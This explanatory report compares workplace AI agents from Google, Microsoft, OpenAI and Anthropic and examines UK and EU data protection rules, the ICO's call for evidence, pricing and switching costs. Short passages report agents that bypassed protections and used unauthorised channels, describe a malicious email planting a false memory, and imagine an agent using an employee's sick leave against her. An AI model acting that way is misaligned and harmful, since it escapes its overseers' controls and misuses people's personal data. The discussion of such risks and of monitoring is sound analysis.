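The location matters because sending personal data from the UK or EU to the United States requires a legal mechanism, such as approved contract clauses. The storage period affects when the data is fully deleted. If a supplier kept each request for 30 days, for example, it could still hold Elena's details for weeks after the employer had deleted its own copy.

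Smart Routing could make the data harder to trace, because it might choose Claude for one job and Gemini for the next. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, suggests that businesses check whether they know, and could tell a customer, which suppliers handle the data in a task. To do that, a company would need a record of the model used for each job. Until Google explains in writing what happens to the data, the company can leave Claude turned off.

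### Purpose limits and a lasting memory

A company may collect personal data only for a specific purpose and generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Suppose the agent remembers Elena's sick leave so that it can write to her deputy instead. Months later, someone asks it to get the best possible price from Norwood. The agent retrieves the memory and suggests closing the deal before Elena returns, because the deputy is inexperienced. This serves the new objective, but Elena would hardly expect anyone to use her illness that way.

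Data minimisation means using only the personal data that the purpose requires. The ICO writes that organisations shouldn't give agents access to information just because it might be useful in the future. That is hard to reconcile with giving an agent a lasting memory, which is valuable because it keeps information for later jobs. Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may access for each purpose. Others preferred to give the agent broader access from the start, because context helps it perform better and personalise its work.

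A company can avoid part of the conflict by limiting what the agent stores. "Put complaints on the first page" is useful for years and reveals nothing about a customer's staff. Instead of "Elena is on sick leave", which reveals personal information about an employee, the agent could store only "Contact the deputy until March" and still write to the right person. That note should also have an expiry date, because the law doesn't allow companies to keep personal data longer than they need it.

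People the ICO consulted pointed out that errors in memory can affect many decisions. If the agent wrongly saves that Elena has left Norwood, it may omit her from every later message. Elena can ask for a correction and for a copy of her data, which the company must normally provide within a month. Administrators may be unable to read employees' saved memories, so a company with 40 salespeople might have to ask all 40 to search their own, as well as searching the coworker agent's memory.

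The agent can also create sensitive data that nobody gave it. For example, it might infer from repeated calendar entries at a clinic that someone is ill. The ICO expects organisations to assess whether an agent could make and use such inferences. If using the agent is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and safeguards.

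### Hiring, staff evaluation and other decisions about people

Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a job applicant or refusing credit to a sole trader could be such a decision, but a discount for Norwood isn't, because Norwood is a company.

EU law allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British rules, although tighter limits remain for special category data. A company that makes such decisions must still tell the person about them and let the person contest them and ask for a human to intervene. The ICO's *Next steps* promised updated guidance to reflect the Act, with public consultations in 2026.

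Involving a person isn't enough if that person doesn't really decide. If an agent ranks 300 applicants and a manager reads only the top ten applications, the agent has in effect rejected the other 290. The EU's highest court took a similar approach to credit scores in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, would add further duties. It classes many uses in employment as high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and monitoring staff performance. A renewals agent that drafts letters to customers wouldn't normally be high-risk, but it could become so if a manager asked it to rank salespeople by performance or assign customers based on each salesperson's past behaviour.

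The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. Employers will then have to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it on them. The system's provider has heavier duties, such as managing its risks and documenting how it works. If Google supplies the agent for general office work and a company turns it into a recruitment system, the company can count as the provider under the Act and take on those duties too.

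Some other duties already apply. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If an agent signs an email "Alex from Renewals", it might not be obvious that AI sent it, even if the address contains the word "agents".

### The UK regulator's call for evidence

The ICO opened its call for evidence on agents on 8 October 2026, the day Google announced the Gemini agent, and accepted responses until 20 November. Rijo (2026) explained in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the 37-page document doesn't create binding rules but sets out how the regulator currently reads the law. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

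Rijo counted the 30 requests for evidence by theme:

| Theme | Requests | Example of what the ICO wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | How logs record an agent's identity with its actions and reveal tampering |
| Transparency | 8 | How summaries and audit trails show what an agent did and whose data it used |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell customers so that they can settle who is controller and processor |
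| Automated decisions | 5 | How logs help to keep decisions with several stages lawful |
| Fairness and purpose limits | 3 | How companies have judged whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How developers justify using personal data to train models that coordinate agents |

Seven additional questions cover adoption, including whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or prevented companies' use of agents. For the Gemini agent, Google's tools already partly answer questions about security, because Agent Identity ties actions to a particular agent. They are less helpful for questions about purpose, because a log can record that the agent opened Elena's file, but not whether the company had a good reason to let it.

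Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels. Google wasn't among the organisations contacted, but it was one of ten developers that had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. Those commitments mainly concern model training and people's rights over their data, so they cover little of how a workplace agent handles a customer's mail.

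The ICO applied its reasoning to agents again on 13 November in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. The report concludes that agents don't create new data protection requirements for advertising, and that an organisation remains responsible for work it has an agent do. The ICO also expects organisations to obtain evidence about a supplier's data sources, purposes and controls instead of relying on contracts alone. Because the report applies general data protection law, an employer using the Gemini agent should expect similar treatment. A test in which the system blocked the agent's attempt to email Elena's details to Northwood would be stronger evidence than a clause in which Google promises to keep data secure.

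As of 5 December, the ICO doesn't appear to have published its findings from the call for evidence. Companies in the private preview therefore have to apply the existing law without specific guidance on when an agent's choices make its supplier a controller, or how long an agent may keep information about someone like Elena.

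## How rival workplace agents compare

Microsoft and OpenAI announced agents much like Google's in the two weeks before Gemini at Work. On 25 September 2026, Microsoft relaunched Copilot, its AI assistant for work, as a single app that includes two agents. Cowork completes defined tasks, such as preparing a customer briefing, according to the Microsoft announcement reprinted in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026). Autopilot, previously called Scout, handles ongoing work. The user gives it a name, role and goal, and it runs in the cloud with its own identity, memory and workspace, according to *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026).

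OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, always-on personal agents in ChatGPT. According to Riley (2026), *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, each one works on its own cloud computer, which its owner can open at any time to see what the agent is doing.

Anthropic's best-known agent for office work is Claude Cowork, which it released in January 2026 as a preview inside its desktop app. Microsoft developed its own Cowork with Anthropic, which is why the names are similar. Anthropic also offers Claude Managed Agents, a service that lets developers run agents on Anthropic's servers. The last column of the table describes Claude Cowork in its first months, and Anthropic has probably extended the product since.

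| | Gemini agent | Microsoft Copilot | OpenAI's dots | Claude Cowork, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work unattended? | Yes, for hours or days | Yes, Autopilot runs in the cloud | Yes, on its own cloud computer | Only while the user's computer and the app stayed on |
| Does it have its own account? | Coworker agents do | Autopilot has its own identity and workspace | Only specialist agents, which OpenAI has previewed | No, it used the files and accounts its user connected |
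| Which models can it use? | Gemini and Claude, with more promised | OpenAI's and Anthropic's | GPT-6 Astra at launch | Claude |
| Which office programs does it act in? | Workspace, and others through connectors | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams | Other companies' programs, through plugins | Files on the computer, and others through connectors |
| How is it priced? | No separate price yet | By usage for Autopilot | Through ChatGPT subscriptions | Through paid Claude subscriptions |
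| Who can use it in December 2026? | Customers Google selects | Cowork: any customer. Autopilot: early-access customers | Subscribers to most paid ChatGPT plans | Not comparable, as the column covers early 2026 |

### Differences that matter to an employer

OpenAI has released its agent most widely. On 2 December, it extended dots to the Plus, Pro and both Business plans worldwide, including the UK and the European Economic Area, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. It also turned them on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so a large employer that hasn't decided whether it wants such agents may already have them. Microsoft made Cowork generally available on 17 November and began releasing Autopilot to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme, as Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. Google's agent was still available only by invitation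 that week.

The products also differ in who starts the work. When nobody has given a dot a task, it looks for ways to help. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. Europa Press reports that the Gemini agent suggests tasks too. OpenAI says one limit on this kind of work is that a dot's connections to its owner's apps are read-only while it looks for something to do, so it can't send a message or change a record.

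That rule is sensible, and an employer could ask Google for the same one. But it wouldn't stop a malicious email from planting a false memory that the dot acts on later, when it has permission to write. OpenAI also automatically reviews actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information, and has a monitoring system that can pause the agent. OpenAI still tells users to check consequential work.

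Microsoft and Google have an advantage over OpenAI because they make their own office software. If the Norwood figures are in Excel, Copilot can update the workbook while colleagues are editing it, and Excel shows what changed and why. The Gemini agent can reach the same workbook through Google's Microsoft 365 connector, but the actions Google has listed for that connector are searching, sending mail and scheduling meetings, not editing files. OpenAI depends on plugins for every office program. Riley reports that these cover more than 4,000 apps, but a plugin that only searches Salesforce would count the same as one that can update a deal.

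Microsoft and Google now take similar approaches to choosing models. Copilot's Auto setting picks a model and an effort level, much as Google's Smart Routing does. Employees can also choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic if their company permits it. Dots ran only on GPT-6 Astra at launch. A company that found the model weak at reading contracts couldn't switch to Claude, but it would need to test its instructions on only one model.

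Pricing may be the largest practical difference. Constantin reports that Microsoft charges for Autopilot by usage. Millward's *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (2026) reports that Microsoft also planned to turn on usage-based billing by default from 2 November for eligible services in Copilot Business, its version for smaller companies. Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) warns that this could raise customers' bills. The risk is greatest with an always-on agent, because the employer may pay for work that nobody requested. Under a subscription, by contrast, OpenAI bears more of the cost when a dot is busy, so it has a reason to limit how much each one does.

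### How new are agents with their own accounts?

Microsoft introduced identities for agents well before Google did. In May 2025 it announced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in Entra, the system many companies use to manage who can sign in to what. That November, at its Ignite conference, it introduced Agent 365, a product for registering and supervising agents (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's preview documentation from the same period describes agents with their own user accounts, which could have a mailbox and belong to groups.

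Agent 365 went on sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month, or as part of a $99 bundle with Microsoft's security products, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 Copilot "Wave 3" expands with more agentic AI control*. A company with 1,000 employees would pay $15,000 a month for it, before the cost of running any agents.

OpenAI also preceded Google, by a smaller margin. In April 2026, its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* presented agents that a team builds once and shares, and that keep working in the cloud under the organisation's permissions. The specialist agents OpenAI previewed in September are closer to Google's coworker agents. An employer gives each one an identity and credentials for a single job, such as processing invoices. Customers begin with a pilot in which OpenAI's engineers help define the agent's responsibilities, so getting started is slower and more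 closely supervised than creating an agent in a conversation.

Google's addition is mostly a simpler package. The agent that employees already use for their own work can create a coworker agent, which gets an address, a calendar and storage in the team's existing office software. These are useful improvements, but a company with Microsoft's tools could already give an agent an account and control its access.

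Microsoft also wants to manage its competitors' agents. It is extending Entra Agent ID to agents built on platforms including Google's Vertex AI, Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's products, and expects to finish in December (Microsoft, 2026). A company connects each platform once, and Agent 365 then copies that platform's agents into a central register that lists their owners and the tools they use. On some platforms, administrators can also see what someone asked an agent to do and whether it succeeded.

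In its post, Microsoft names Vertex AI, Google's older brand for its developer platform, but doesn't mention coworker agents in Workspace. If Microsoft does cover them, the renewals agent would have one identity from Google and another from Microsoft. Revoking the Microsoft identity should cut off the agent's access to programs that rely on Entra. It wouldn't necessarily close the agent's Gmail account, so in an emergency an administrator would need to know which system controls which access.

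Microsoft says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. This strongly suggests that large numbers of agents have identities, but it is poor evidence that people use them. Agents on a connected platform enter the register automatically, so one connection could add thousands that employees tried once and forgot.

### The case for Google and the case against

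Google owns a widely used office suite, a large cloud business and a leading family of models. In April, SiliconANGLE's *Maximizing Gemini* (2026) called Google the only one of the largest cloud suppliers with a leading model of its own. This could help Google, which can change Docs or Gmail to suit the agent without negotiating with another company, design its chips and models together, and run jobs on Gemini without paying an outside laboratory. SiliconANGLE adds that Google's cloud revenue grew 48% year on year in the last quarter of 2025, faster than its two main rivals'. That growth reflects demand for Google's cloud in general and came almost a year before the Gemini agent existed.

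The benefit is clearest for companies that already use Workspace. CCS Insight's *Google Workspace Studio Signals a New Front Line for Business-First AI Agents* (December 2025) assessed an earlier Google tool that employees use to build their own agents. It found that the tool gave these companies a practical way to start and needed less specialised configuration than some alternatives. But it found that the strength of Microsoft, SAP and ServiceNow lay in deeper operational work with systems such as those that hold a company's accounts and orders. A company might therefore choose Google for briefings and correspondence but want another supplier's agent to process its invoices.

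Much of the world's office work is also done in Microsoft's programs. Spataro writes that customers add 90 billion emails and 10 billion files to Microsoft 365 every week. When a company keeps its files there, owning Docs and Gmail gives Google little advantage, and its agent has to work through connectors that Microsoft can influence. Microsoft's counterpart to Workspace Intelligence is called Work IQ. Spataro says it finds what matters for a task and ignores the rest, giving answers that ordinary connections to the data can't match. Google makes much the same promise, and neither announcement includes a test that would let a customer compare them.

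Owning a leading model matters less now that customers can get several models from one supplier. Microsoft can offer GPT and Claude, though it built neither, and Google sells Claude alongside Gemini. Google's models have done very well on simulated office tasks, but other models lead on different professional work, so customers may benefit more from having a choice of models than from Google owning one.

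The analyst Mahmoud Ramin thinks Google's launch doesn't create a new category of product. Other products already offered long-running work, shared team agents, a choice of models and separate identities before 8 October, which supports his view. His point is a good response to Google's language about a universal agent, but it gives Workspace customers little reason not to try the product, since it could still be the best in its category.

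Abdo and Smith (2026) report in *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* that Gartner, a large research firm, placed Agent 365 among the leading platforms for managing agents. This ranking doesn't settle how the agents themselves compare either, because it covers the tools for supervising them, and a well-supervised agent can still write bad briefings.

Small trials may not separate the rivals. Suppose one agent completes 60% of a company's jobs correctly and another completes 70%. With 30 different jobs for each, the standard error of the difference is

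√(0.6 × 0.4/30 + 0.7 × 0.3/30) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points, which is larger than the real gap. The worse agent could easily win. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the company would need about 350 jobs for each agent. Giving both agents the same jobs would usually reduce that number, since an unlucky choice of hard jobs would then affect both.

### How hard it is to leave

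A company that chooses Claude inside the Gemini agent relies less on Google's models but is still almost as dependent on Google, because the skills, memories, accounts and permissions remain in Google's system.

Skills are the easiest to move, because they are mostly text. Anthropic published the `SKILL.md` format as an open standard in December 2025, so the sales team's briefing instructions could work with another supplier's agent after little or no editing. The team would still have to test them on the new model and rewrite any step that names a Google tool. Connectors built on the Model Context Protocol also carry over. Another agent that supports the protocol can use the company's own Salesforce server, but would need new credentials and approval.

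Memories are harder to move to another supplier. An employee could copy out a list of saved facts, but what the agent inferred from two years of email may not be on any list. The embeddings that help the agent find memories won't work with a different embedding model, because the same numbers would stand for different meanings. The new supplier would have to recalculate them from the original text. A company can protect itself by putting lasting rules, such as who approves discounts, in skills or ordinary documents, and leaving only personal preferences in memory.

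Agent accounts could take the most work to move to another supplier. The company owns its domain, so it can redirect mail for `renewals@agents.company.com`, and it can move the agent's files. But colleagues have shared folders with a Google account, administrators have written roles in Google's permission system, and the rules in Agent Gateway apply to Google's identities. Someone has to rebuild these permissions by hand, because SPIFFE, the open standard behind the agents' names, doesn't define what an agent may do.

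Suppose a company has 60 skills that take two hours each to move and test, and 200 coworker agents that take three hours each to rebuild. The move would take 120 + 600 = 720 hours, or $28,800 at $40 an hour. If the rival product saved $5 a month for each of 1,000 employees, the move would pay for itself in about six months. With only 50 coworker agents, it would take about two months. These invented figures leave out the mistakes agents would make while relearning what the old ones had learned, but they show why a company should be slower to create coworker agents' accounts than to write skills.

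Open standards can also let a company leave gradually. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different suppliers pass tasks to each other. The renewals agent could stay with Google while an OpenAI agent took over invoices, if both products supported the protocol. The two agents would exchange requests and results but keep separate memories, and the company would have to manage two sets of permissions and two bills.

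A register such as Agent 365 makes a mixture of agents from different vendors easier to supervise, but it shifts some of the company's dependence to Microsoft. A company that replaced Google's agent could keep its central list of agent owners and its access policies. To replace Agent 365, it would have to reconnect every agent platform it used.
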